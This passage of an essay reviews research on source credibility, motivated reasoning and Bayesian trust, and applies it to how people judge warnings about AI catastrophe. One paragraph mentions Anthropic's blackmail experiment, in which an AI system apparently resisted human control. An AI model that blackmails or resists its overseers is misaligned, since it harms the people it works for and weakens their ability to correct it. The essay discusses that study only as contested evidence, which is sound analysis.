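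Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2006), in *When credibility attacks*, tested this in two experiments in which people learned the source only after the message. A credible source produced more favorable attitudes than one with low credibility when the arguments were strong and people had responded with favorable thoughts, but less favorable attitudes when the arguments were weak and people had already thought of objections.

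Suppose someone reads an article about AI risk, finds it unconvincing and then sees Hinton's name at the bottom. On the Yale model, the name should make the reader more inclined to agree. On the self-validation hypothesis, it may instead make the reader more confident that the case is weak, since the author's ignorance can no longer explain the weakness. Newspapers often print opinion writers' credentials at the end, so readers may well read the arguments first. Hovland and Weiss also put the source's name at the end of each article, but their analysis didn't separate readers who had thought of objections from readers who hadn't.

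### One route or two

Kruglanski and Thompson question whether there are two routes. They imagine an environmental specialist, Dr. Smith, who says that freon destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener believes that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, and so agrees. Another believes that experts' opinions are correct, notes that Smith is an expert, and agrees too. Dual-route models would put the first listener on the central route and the second on the peripheral route. But both listeners draw a conclusion from a general rule and a fact. Kruglanski and Thompson see arguments and information about the source as two kinds of evidence, and think the difference matters no more than whether a painkiller comes as a tablet or a caplet.

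Kruglanski and Thompson argue that whether people rely on a piece of evidence depends on how relevant it seems and how much work it takes to use. In the Missouri experiment, the students learned who the source was from a short description but had to listen to a whole recording for the arguments. Students with little at stake may have relied on the source because it was the easiest evidence to use. If so, a researcher could reverse the pattern by giving a long, complicated account of the source and one short argument. The most involved people would then rely on the source most. Kruglanski and Thompson reported new data in line with their single-route view.

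They also questioned the evidence that opinions formed through the central route last longer. In one experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Martin Heesacker, the strong arguments always came from a prestigious source and the weak ones from a source with little prestige. The involved students' opinions lasted longer, but those students may have thought carefully about the source as well as the arguments.

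Petty, Christian Wheeler and George Bizer replied in the same issue of the journal that their model had never equated sources with cues or messages with arguments. The model concerns how people think about a piece of information, and the same information can work as a cue for one person and as an argument for another. The earlier work supports this. Petty and his colleagues had criticized Chaiken on the grounds that the number of arguments, a feature of the message, could act as a cue, and the 1986 version of the model allowed a source to serve as an argument. Kruglanski and Thompson knew this, but saw no need for two functions because they thought a single process of drawing conclusions from evidence was enough.

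The reply answers the simplest version of the objection but makes the two-route model harder to test. If a source can be a cue, an argument, a reason to pay attention or a cause of bias, almost any result will fit one of these roles. To test the model, researchers have to establish how much people were thinking without inferring it from whether the source affected them.

### Reading a warning about AI

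Even people who read a warning of AI catastrophe carefully may still be influenced by the messenger. We could expect them to respond only to the arguments if they could judge those arguments, knew that the matter affected them and found the evidence clear, but often none of these conditions holds.

A reader can follow every step of Hinton's argument about the subgoals an AI system might develop and still have no idea whether it is true of real systems. To judge that, they would need to know how training shapes what a system does and whether its developers could detect and correct a dangerous tendency. Even specialists disagree about this. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that readers who care but cannot judge will rely on their opinion of Hinton, or of LeCun when they read his dismissals. This reliance may be reasonable, as the theory of epistemic vigilance emphasizes, but it means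 that effort alone won't stop the source from influencing them.

The Missouri students could tell from a date whether the exam would affect them, but people disagree about whether the danger from AI will affect them. Someone who accepts Hinton's estimate of 10% within a decade has a strong reason to study the arguments, while someone who accepts Huang's "zero chance" has very little. Undecided people may be in the middle of the scale, where a respected source persuades them to read closely. Whether they become more worried will then depend on how convincing they find the arguments.

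Much of the evidence is also ambiguous. Readers of Anthropic's blackmail experiment who trusted the company's researchers could see an early sign of a machine resisting human control, while those who suspected a publicity stunt could see a test contrived to produce that result. Both groups might have read the whole report carefully. The XT-100 experiment suggests that careful reading would not remove the difference, and could even give each group more reasons for its view. But the participants in that experiment probably had no prior opinion of the XT-100, whereas many people already have opinions about AI, which could bias their reading as much as the source does.

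Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same warning from a more credible source, a less credible source or no named source, with arguments that a pretest had shown to be strong, weak or ambiguous. They could use Chaiken's method and tell some participants that they will have to discuss the topic later, since they can't plausibly tell half of them that human extinction would not affect them. They could also give some participants a short course on how AI systems are trained. If the source mattered less to those who had taken the course, lack of knowledge would be part of the explanation. If the source mattered less only when the arguments were clear, ambiguity would be the more likely reason.

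Participants would also need to write down their thoughts, and some should learn the source before reading and others afterwards. Learning the source afterwards cannot bias the first reading, but it can change how confident people are in the thoughts they already have.

The sample would have to be much larger than in the classic experiments, such as the one by Petty and his colleagues, which had 145 participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.3 between two sources, a researcher needs about 350 people. Showing that the difference is 0.3 among inattentive readers and zero among attentive ones requires about 1,400, because the researcher must compare two differences, each measured on only half of the participants.

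## The third account: shared values decide who is seen as an expert

In the experiments behind the first two accounts, most participants ranked the sources in the same order. Yale students trusted Oppenheimer more than *Pravda*, and Missouri students thought a Princeton professor's commission better qualified than a high school class. The third account covers cases where groups disagree about who is an expert. It comes from research on risk and includes two related theories. According to the salient value similarity model, people trust risk managers who seem to share their values. Cultural cognition is the stronger claim that people's values also shape whom they consider an expert.

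### Trusting people with similar values

Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich developed the salient value similarity model in the 1990s. Few people can check how well a regulator oversees a nuclear plant, so they ask whether the regulator seems to share their values. The "salient" values are those that seem to matter for the decision. Someone who thinks safety should come before cost will trust an agency that appears to agree, and may not care what its officials think about taxes.

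Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students at the University of Zurich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. In their model, shared values produce trust, and trust makes a technology seem more beneficial and less risky. The model fitted the students' answers very well. They define social trust, as quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust, as a willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing technology, the environment, medicine or public safety. Social trust differs from credibility because someone can believe a company's account of a danger and still not want the company in charge of it. Amodei asks to be both believed and trusted when he warns about swarms of AI agents while his company continues to build AI.

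A survey of this kind can't show that shared values lead to trust. People who like nuclear power may trust whoever runs it and then assume that the operators think as they do. Researchers call this explanation the associationist approach. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2006), in *Prior attitudes, salient value similarity, and dimensionality*, combined it with value similarity and a "dimensional" approach, which divides trust into components much as the Yale model does. They tested the combined model with three British datasets on genetically modified food. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the literature and concluded that the importance of trust varies by hazard and by group, and that most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause.

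### The two value scales

Cultural cognition starts from the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who used two dimensions to classify people's preferences about how society should be organized. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues measure these preferences with two questionnaires.

The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale concerns whether status, rights and duties should depend on characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and class. People at the hierarchical end tend to agree, for example, that many of society's problems come from the decline of the traditional family. The individualism–communitarianism scale concerns whether people should look after themselves or the community should look after them. Individualists tend to agree that society works best when it lets people take responsibility for their own lives. The scales are separate, so a person can be a hierarchical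 individualist, a hierarchical communitarian, an egalitarian individualist or an egalitarian communitarian.

Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people see danger in activities they already disapprove of. Individualists dismiss many environmental risks because acknowledging them would justify restrictions on markets. Egalitarians readily believe the same risks are real because they associate industry with inequality. Kahan and his colleagues proposed that values have this effect partly because people trust experts who seem to share their outlook.

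### The same scientist with two opinions

The best-known test is *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* by Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman (2011). They showed about 1,500 American adults three fictional scientists, each with a doctorate from one elite university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. One had written a book on climate change, another on nuclear waste, and the third on laws that let people carry concealed handguns. They asked participants to imagine that a friend was thinking of reading each book.

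The researchers randomly gave each scientist one of two positions. In the high-risk version, the climate scientist wrote that humans are causing dangerous global warming, the nuclear engineer wrote that burying radioactive waste is unsafe, and the criminologist wrote that concealed handguns increase crime. In the low-risk version, the climate scientist called the evidence inconclusive, the engineer called burial safe, and the criminologist wrote that concealed handguns reduce crime. Participants then said whether they agreed that the author was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable expert" on the subject.

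When the climate scientist described a serious danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When the same man with the same credentials called the evidence inconclusive, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to call him an expert. The groups split the same way over the other two scientists. Participants also tended to believe that most scientists agreed with them, perhaps because they had not been counting those who disagreed.

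The question combined trustworthiness and knowledge, so someone who answered no could have thought the scientist ignorant, dishonest or both. The experiment measured what people thought of the scientist but not whether he changed their minds.

### Advocates for and against a vaccine

An earlier experiment did measure opinions. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) studied the dispute over vaccinating all American schoolgirls against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Hierarchists could object that the program seemed to condone sex among girls, and individualists could object that it interfered with private decisions.

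The 1,538 participants rated the vaccine's risks and benefits on several questions, which the researchers combined into a four-point scale of perceived risk. One group of 254 read no arguments first. Another 252 read an argument for vaccination and an argument against it, without named authors. The remaining 1,032 read the same two arguments under the photographs of two fictional policy experts, both white men on the faculty of a major university. The researchers randomly chose each participant's two experts from a set of four and randomly assigned each expert a side. Participants could infer the experts' values only from their faces and book titles. The hierarchical individualist had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*. In pretests, people had guessed each man's values as intended.

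They then calculated how far each participant's values were from those of each expert. If H and I are scores on the hierarchy and individualism scales, the distance is

distance = √((H of participant − H of expert)² + (I of participant − I of expert)²)

The distance to the vaccine's supporter minus the distance to its opponent shows how much closer a participant is to the opponent. The higher this number, the riskier participants thought the vaccine was, even after the researchers controlled for participants' own values. The table shows the perceived risk that the statistical models predict for the two groups the researchers expected to differ most.

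| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| A hierarchical individualist against the vaccine, an egalitarian communitarian for it | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Two experts equally close to the participant's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| An egalitarian communitarian against the vaccine, a hierarchical individualist for it | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

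Swapping the two experts almost removed the disagreement between the groups. But the last three rows come from an equation that assumes closeness has a straight-line effect, so they aren't the averages of people who saw each pair. The researchers also ran the condition with experts some months after the others, so comparing the last three rows with each other is safer than comparing them with the first two. Kahan and colleagues attributed the effect to credibility, but they never asked participants how knowledgeable or honest the experts seemed, and they acknowledged that they could not say how shared values make a source credible.

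Kahan and colleagues thought that recruiting messengers from the side inclined to disagree could backfire on campaigners. Their example was Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007. The public soon learned that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his campaign, and the legislature overturned the order. Kahan and colleagues preferred debates in which people of varied values speak on both sides and sincerely hold their positions. A conservative YouTube presenter who warned about AI for a fee could meet the same suspicion as Perry.

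### Political allies and an unrelated task

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people also prefer their political allies as sources on a subject that, unlike a vaccine mandate, has nothing to do with politics. American participants tried to learn which colored shapes were "blaps", a category the experimenters had made up. Between shapes, they answered questions about political issues. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four supposed participants, which were computer programs shown as pictures of animals. Two of these sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. In each pair, one source classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other classified half correctly, no better than guessing.

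Participants then rated the sources' competence at the shape task. Next they judged 120 new shapes. For each shape, they chose one of two sources and could see that source's answer before making a final decision. They expected a bonus for doing well. The experimenters ran the study twice, with 97 and 101 people in the final samples.

| Source | Rated competence out of 100 (first, second experiment) | Share of choices (first, second experiment) |
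|---|---|---|
| Political ally, usually right | 75, 72 | 33%, 33% |
| Political ally, guessing | 69, 67 | 30%, 27% |
| Political opponent, usually right | 63, 62 | 24%, 23% |
| Political opponent, guessing | 56, 58 | 13%, 18% |

In both experiments, participants rated the ally who guessed as more competent than the opponent who was usually right. They also chose the ally more often, but the difference was significant only in the first experiment (p = .038, versus p = .11 in the second). In the first experiment, they gave up their own answer 57% of the time when the guessing ally disagreed with them and 42% of the time when the guessing opponent did.

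Political agreement raised the competence ratings about twice as much as accuracy did. But the sources' rates of agreement were 60 percentage points apart and their rates of accuracy only 30, so this doesn't mean people care about politics twice as much as about being right. The experimenters also kept only participants who could say which sources were more similar to them, and dropped more than a third of those who finished the first stage. They didn't test whether participants knew which sources were more accurate. The final samples may therefore include too many people who had paid attention to politics and too few who had paid attention to the shapes.

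Even so, the experiments measured perceived competence directly, which the two studies by Kahan and his colleagues did not. Perceived competence rose with political agreement. An analysis of the first experiment suggests that these inflated ratings accounted for about 40% of the preference for political allies. The rest may have come from liking them, or wanting to hear from them whether or not they were right.

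### Motivated reasoning or different starting beliefs

Kahan explains his results by politically motivated reasoning, which he defines in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* as the tendency to credit evidence selectively, so that beliefs about policy-relevant facts stay in line with those of one's group. By this explanation, the hierarchical individualist dismisses the climate scientist because accepting him would put the individualist at odds with friends and neighbors.

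But two people with no such motive could also disagree about the scientist. Suppose two readers know that a professor has good credentials, and each is 70% sure that he is a real expert. Both think that real experts get questions like this right 90% of the time and that other people do no better than a coin toss. The professor then says that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. One reader already thought this 90% likely to be true. For that reader, the chance that a real expert would say it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and Bayes' rule gives

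P(expert) = (0.7 × 0.82) / (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.79

The other reader thought the claim was only 10% likely. The same calculation gives an 18% chance that a real expert would say it, and a 46% chance that the professor is an expert. Both readers followed the same rule, and it was reasonable for both to count a claim they thought false as evidence against the person who made it.

The 2011 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because people with different values also began with different beliefs about the climate. The vaccine experiment comes closer, because it varied only the experts' values and kept the arguments the same. But a participant might still have reasonably thought that an expert who shared her values would have looked into the things that worried her.

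That defense is harder to make for the shapes. Each source gave 20 answers in the first stage, and 16 right answers out of 20 are about 47 times as likely from someone with 80% accuracy as from someone guessing. A participant who kept count would have needed a very strong prior belief in political allies' judgment to prefer an ally who was guessing. But few people keep count, and Marks and colleagues proposed the halo effect as an explanation, in which a good impression of a person in one respect improves impressions of them in other respects. This is a mistake, but people can make it without wanting to protect their group's beliefs.

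Kahan lists whether politically motivated reasoning is rational as an unsettled question. On the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, he says that relying on people with a similar outlook is part of a generally reliable way to find out what is known. Nobody can check most of science, and people can more easily tell who knows what among those they understand. He thinks the method fails when people's answers to a factual question become a sign of which opposing group they belong to.

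### Criticisms and replies

Values explain only a small part of why people disagree about risks. In the vaccine experiment, the two value scales and the participants' closeness to the experts together accounted for 7% of the variation in perceived risk. In the 1990s, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had also objected that values explained little in earlier tests of Douglas's theory. Groups at opposite corners of the value map can still differ considerably, as the gap of 0.83 points shows, but most people are nearer the middle, so the theory explains why two camps form better than it predicts what an individual will think.

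The results also seem to depend on the country. *Truth over identity?* (2022) tested the general idea that people hold beliefs to fit in with their group, using data on climate change from 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel. According to its title, cultural cognition "weakly replicates". The study did not repeat the experiment with fictional scientists. Attempts to replicate other findings from Kahan's program have also had mixed results. In one study, people with better number skills were more divided in how they read politically charged data, but a later attempt to replicate this failed.

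Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, has been the most persistent critic. In a 2015 conceptual critique, he argued that the thesis is nearly circular. The value scales measure attitudes toward things like government interference and equality, so they unsurprisingly predict opinions on regulation, and calling the result "culture" does not explain it. He and his colleagues also dispute the prediction that telling people about a scientific consensus will drive them further apart. In several of their experiments, telling people that nearly all climate scientists agree about global warming brought liberals and conservatives closer together, at least in their estimates of how many scientists agree.

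Kahan and Braman called the thesis a "conjecture" in a 2006 essay, and Kahan later wrote in a blog post, *Weekend update*, that he was happy for people to keep calling it one. Calling it a conjecture doesn't answer the charge of circularity. Kahan responded to the consensus experiments by reanalyzing one of them, and argued that the message had changed what people thought scientists believed but had done little to change people's own views on climate policy. In *Reply to 'Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma'*, Kahan and Carpenter agreed with van der Linden and his colleagues that more studies were needed outside the laboratory, but credited laboratory work with debunking the idea that political conflict over science comes from the public's ignorance of the findings.

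### Has AI risk divided people by their values?

Cultural cognition does not predict that every risk will divide people. The Cultural Cognition Project compares the HPV vaccine with the vaccine against hepatitis B, which is also sexually transmitted. When federal health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all children, most states adopted it without controversy, and the vaccination rate stayed above 90% while legislatures fought over the HPV vaccine. The two vaccines differed in other ways, including the age at which children received them, so the comparison is only suggestive. Kahan argued in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that people became more divided over the HPV vaccine when news reports or the apparent values of advocates suggested that groups were in conflict over it. He and three colleagues later reported that Americans were not much divided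 over the Zika virus until they read articles linking it to climate change or illegal immigration.

If this account is right, then before AI catastrophe becomes a partisan issue, people's scores on the value scales should only weakly predict whether they are worried, and people with different values should rate Hinton's expertise similarly. Once the issue is partisan, the groups should disagree about whether Hinton or LeCun is the real expert, and reading the same balanced article should move their views further apart. Each group should also come to believe that most AI scientists agree with it.

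The theory is less clear about which group would take which position. If AI followed the pattern of climate change, individualists would dismiss the warnings because the proposed remedies restrict business, and egalitarians would believe them because the danger comes from large corporations. But egalitarians could just as easily distrust warnings from rich executives, and hierarchists could take seriously the prospect of machines that no longer obey people. Since the theory could explain any of these outcomes, none would be strong evidence for it.

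In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. That gap is roughly what the salient value similarity model would lead us to expect with a Republican in the White House.

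The survey is a poor test of cultural cognition because it measured party affiliation instead of values and asked about AI in daily life instead of extinction. It also predates Coxon's resignation and Amodei's proposals for speed limits, which made the warnings more prominent and tied them to particular laws. If one party supports those laws and the other opposes them, people who now see the warnings as scientific opinion could begin to see them as partisan.

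## The fourth account: listeners check their sources for good reasons

A listener who believes one speaker more readily than another may be reasoning well. Few people can check what a vaccine does or how a company trained its AI system, so it makes sense to ask who is likely to know and who might want to mislead them. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental capacities for doing this, which protect them from misinformation and allow them to trust each other much of the time.

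### Why communication needs checks

Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to affect their listeners, which a falsehood sometimes does better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them so often that listeners would do better to stop listening, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. Because people do talk all the time, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must be good enough at deciding whom to trust for communication to benefit both sides on average.

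Deception is a greater danger than honest mistakes. Honest mistakes alone wouldn't create this problem, because other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't, so we could gain from believing them even if we never checked their competence.

Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people don't fear collisions because they all casually watch where others are going, and watch more closely when someone looks distracted or aggressive.

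The evolutionary argument shows at most that people's checks work well enough on average, not that they work on every kind of message. For most of human history, people listened mainly to neighbors they would meet again, about matters they could often look into. People watching a television interview about machines that don't exist yet are unlikely to meet the speaker and usually can't look into the claims themselves.

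### Checking the source and checking the content

Listeners can ask whether to believe a speaker or whether to believe a claim. On the first question, Sperber and colleagues say a reliable informant must be competent and benevolent, which is close to the Yale model's expertise and trustworthiness. They add that both qualities depend on the topic, the audience and the circumstances. For example, an expert on Japanese prints may be a good guide to them except when she is selling one.

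Judging a speaker this precisely takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. In an experiment by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, participants rated the trustworthiness of strangers' faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with those of people who had no time limit. The experiment shows that people form such impressions quickly, but it doesn't show that the impressions are accurate.

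On the second question, listeners compare a claim with the related beliefs that come to mind as they interpret it. If the claim conflicts with a loosely held belief and the speaker seems knowledgeable, they can change the belief. If the speaker seems unreliable, they can ignore the claim. The choice is harder when a trusted speaker contradicts a firm belief, because listeners must then revise either the belief or their trust in the speaker. For example, a reader who respects Hinton but finds human extinction absurd must either take extinction more seriously or think less of Hinton.

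A speaker whom listeners don't trust can still persuade them with an argument, because listeners can judge for themselves whether the conclusion follows. Sperber and his co-author Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, think that human reasoning evolved largely to help people persuade others and avoid being misled. On their view, this is why people are good at finding reasons for their own side but more demanding when they judge other people's reasons.

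Arguments help a distrusted speaker only if listeners can check the premises. Most listeners can't check, for example, whether real AI systems have the goals that Hinton's argument assumes, so they go back to judging the source.

### What young children can do

If people have an evolved capacity for vigilance, it should appear early in life. Sperber and colleagues review evidence that 16-month-old infants notice when someone uses the wrong word for a familiar object, and that two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false. By three, children prefer informants who have been accurate before. In one set of experiments, most three-year-olds trusted what they saw even after several adults in a row gave an obviously false answer.

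Children understand deception later. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with children aged three to five. Three-year-olds already preferred the word of a kind speaker to that of a mean one. But children did not understand that what a known liar told them was false until they were about four, and they continued to get better at recognizing lies at ages four and five.

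The children's early preference for kind speakers may therefore have little to do with vigilance. A three-year-old who doesn't yet understand what a lie is might just like nice people. The findings on accuracy are better evidence of vigilance, although the children in those studies could usually see who was right, as when an adult called a ball a shoe. Adults who listen to forecasts about AI rarely get such clear feedback.

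### A warning as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a formal account of how much a warning should change a listener's mind. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how likely this speaker was to give this warning if AI is dangerous with how likely they were to give it if AI is not dangerous.

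Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 5 to 95 (about 0.053). She hears a warning from a commentator who is alarmed by most new technologies. He would have warned with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so her odds rise to about 0.066, or a probability of about 6%.

Suppose the warning instead comes from an engineer who almost never speaks in public, and who would have warned with probability 0.05 if the danger were real and 0.005 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds rise to 0.53 and the listener's belief to about 34%.

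The engineer would probably have kept quiet even about a real danger, but this doesn't weaken the warning once it comes. The warning's strength depends only on how many times more likely the engineer is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. The same reticence makes the engineer's silence weak evidence that there is no danger. It should lower the listener's belief only from 5% to 4.8%, while the commentator's silence should lower it to 4.2%.

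Expertise and trustworthiness both affect the likelihood ratio. People who can't tell whether AI is dangerous are equally likely to warn whether it is or not, so their ratio is 1 and their warnings shouldn't change how worried listeners are. The same is true of an expert who would warn regardless of the facts. If a speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, a warning should make listeners less worried.

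Listeners are often unsure how reliable a speaker is. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, deal with this by averaging over the possibilities:

P(warning if real) = P(reliable) × P(warning if real and the speaker is reliable) + P(unreliable) × P(warning if real and the speaker is unreliable)

The same formula, with "not real" in place of "real", gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the head of an AI laboratory is reliable. A reliable head would warn if the danger were real and not otherwise, while an unreliable one would warn half the time in either case. The probability of a warning is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a warning raises the listener's belief that the danger is real from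 5% to about 17%.

To raise the listener's belief further, he has to become more credible. Claiming stronger evidence wouldn't help, because the example already assumes that a reliable head's warning would be conclusive. If an outside audit persuaded her that he was 90% likely to be reliable, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the same warning would raise her belief from 5% to 50%.

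### Shortcut or evidence?

Persuasion researchers have usually held that people rely on the source when they aren't thinking about the arguments. In the Bayesian account, people who think hard about an argument still need to know its source, because most arguments include facts they can't verify. Kruglanski and Thompson also treat the source as evidence, but Bayes' rule specifies how much a given source should matter.

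The accounts differ on how the Missouri students should have responded to the proposed exam. The strong arguments included statistics and other data, which a Princeton professor's commission is presumably more likely than a high school class to have gathered properly. By Bayes' rule, the students who might have to take the exam should therefore have found the strong arguments more convincing from the commission, however carefully they were listening. But the source made almost no difference to these students.

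This result fits the elaboration likelihood model better. But the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The students may also have assumed that the high school class had copied its figures from a reliable source. The Bayesian account makes the less involved students look more sensible, because they relied on the commission's name, which was reasonable evidence and took little effort to use.

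### When many people sign the same warning

If several people reach the same conclusion independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose ten researchers sign a warning and each signature has a likelihood ratio of 2. Their combined ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which would raise a listener's confidence in the warning from 5% to about 98%.

Now suppose that all ten researchers rely on a report from one laboratory, and that each would sign if the report was alarming and refuse otherwise. Once the first has signed, the other nine are certain to sign too, whether or not the report is right. Those nine signatures each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so all ten provide no more evidence than the first alone, and the listener should raise their estimate only from 5% to about 10%.

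Real signatories are usually somewhere in between. *The impact of partial source dependence on belief and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) examines this case. The hundreds of people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had read many of the same papers and talked to many of the same colleagues. When Hubinger confirmed Coxon's account of what AI developers believe, he added less evidence than someone who had never worked at Anthropic would have, because both men had worked there. A second signature can still add evidence when the signatories share information. Someone who examines the laboratory's data and could have found a mistake gives listeners another reason to believe the report.

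The number of signatures can also mislead because lists of signatories don't normally include the people who refused to sign. A list of 300 names is stronger evidence if the organizers asked 400 people than if they asked 10,000.

Sperber and colleagues doubt that people's ordinary vigilance copes well with this problem. In a conversation, people can often tell that two friends heard a rumor from the same person. But when an idea spreads through a whole society, they can mistake thousands of repetitions for thousands of separate reasons to believe it. Reputations spread in the same way, so a scientist may be famous partly because everyone has heard that he is. Sperber and colleagues think institutions can do better, for instance when scientists review one another's work before publication.

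Experiments by Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil, published in 2019, support these doubts. Participants read several articles that reached the same conclusion. They were about as confident in that conclusion when all the articles relied on one original source as when each relied on a different one. This was true even right after they had said that agreement between independent sources is more believable.

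### Do people reason this way?

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short conversations. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one or fifty experiments found no side effects. He says he read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address like "excitingnews". The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be.

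Both the source and the number of experiments affected the ratings. Strong evidence from a reliable source raised ratings by more than the sum of the two separate effects (p < .01), as the formula predicts. However, the students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, which may differ from how convinced they would be themselves.

The second experiment therefore measured people's own beliefs. Before and after reading a message, 120 students at Cardiff University said whether they thought an energy drink called Fizz would give them more energy. The message came from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email, and it contained test results, praise from athletes, or remarks about the drink's bubbles and name.

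Only the praise from athletes was significantly more persuasive from the watchdog than from the junk email. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They also imply that the test results did slightly better in the junk email, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Hahn and colleagues considered the whole pattern compatible with Bayes' rule. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because the rule allows the gap between two sources to grow or shrink as the arguments improve, depending on how convinced people already are.

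Numerical predictions are harder to satisfy. In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) built a Bayesian model that includes both an expert's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had endorsed it, and their ratings were "broadly consistent" with the model.

People may also be able to test what a source tells them. *False prophets and Cassandra's curse* (Pilditch, Madsen and Custers, 2019) distinguishes judging a report by its source's perceived credibility from checking it against first-hand evidence. The title refers to sources who are credible but wrong, and to Cassandra, who in Greek myth was right but not believed. Experience can correct misplaced trust or doubt about advice on which of two routes to work is faster, but not about a warning of human extinction.

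People also make some errors that better vigilance should prevent. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* reports two studies, of 104 and 204 people, in which participants repeatedly chose between options and received feedback from sources that differed in honesty. The researchers told them how often each source lied. Participants learned more from the honest sources, as they should. But they also learned from a source that lied half the time, even though its feedback was no better than a coin toss. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after positive feedback from this source, which made their decisions worse.

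A reviewer of *Disinformation elicits learning biases* doubted that the paper proved people's learning was non-Bayesian, because the Bayesian models it used for comparison were rather simple. Participants might, for example, have suspected that the source was more honest than the researchers claimed. In older experiments, people who watched an experimenter draw colored chips from a bag changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Hahn and colleagues similarly suggested that these people may not have fully trusted the experimenter.

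Both explanations are plausible, but they show how hard the Bayesian account is to refute. Its defenders can say that people who learn too little distrusted the source, and that people who learn too much trusted it more than they were supposed to. To rule out such explanations, researchers would have to measure participants' trust separately before predicting their beliefs.

### Are people gullible after all?

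Mercier has made the broadest case that people are not gullible. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he reviewed research on religion, propaganda, political campaigns, advertising and rumors, and concluded that mass persuasion usually changes few minds. He argues that when false messages succeed, it is mostly because they fit what the audience already believed. People are especially reluctant to accept claims that would require them to make a sacrifice. If he is right, those who warn about AI should worry more about being ignored than about causing panic, since they ask people to slow down a profitable industry over a danger most have never seen.

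Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) applies the argument to recent cases. Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* discusses one of them, the rumor that a child sex ring operated from the basement of a pizzeria in Washington. Millions of people spread it, and one man stormed the restaurant with an assault rifle. Mercier emphasizes that few of the others acted as if they seriously believed it. Likewise, someone may tell a pollster that AI could end humanity without that belief affecting their vote.

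A critic can accept much of this and still think Mercier is too optimistic. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* considers his example of advertisements for nearly identical brands of soda or toothpaste. A shopper loses nothing by letting an advertisement decide between them, so being swayed doesn't show gullibility. But the review points out that responding to such minor cues also gives others opportunities to manipulate or deceive.

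The philosopher Kourken Michaelian has attacked the account more directly, including in a paper called "In Defence of Gullibility". He relies on research showing that people are bad at spotting lies. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo put their average accuracy at 54%, when guessing would give 50%. Michaelian argues that if most of what people hear is nevertheless true, this must be because most speakers are honest, and that listeners' vigilance contributes little.

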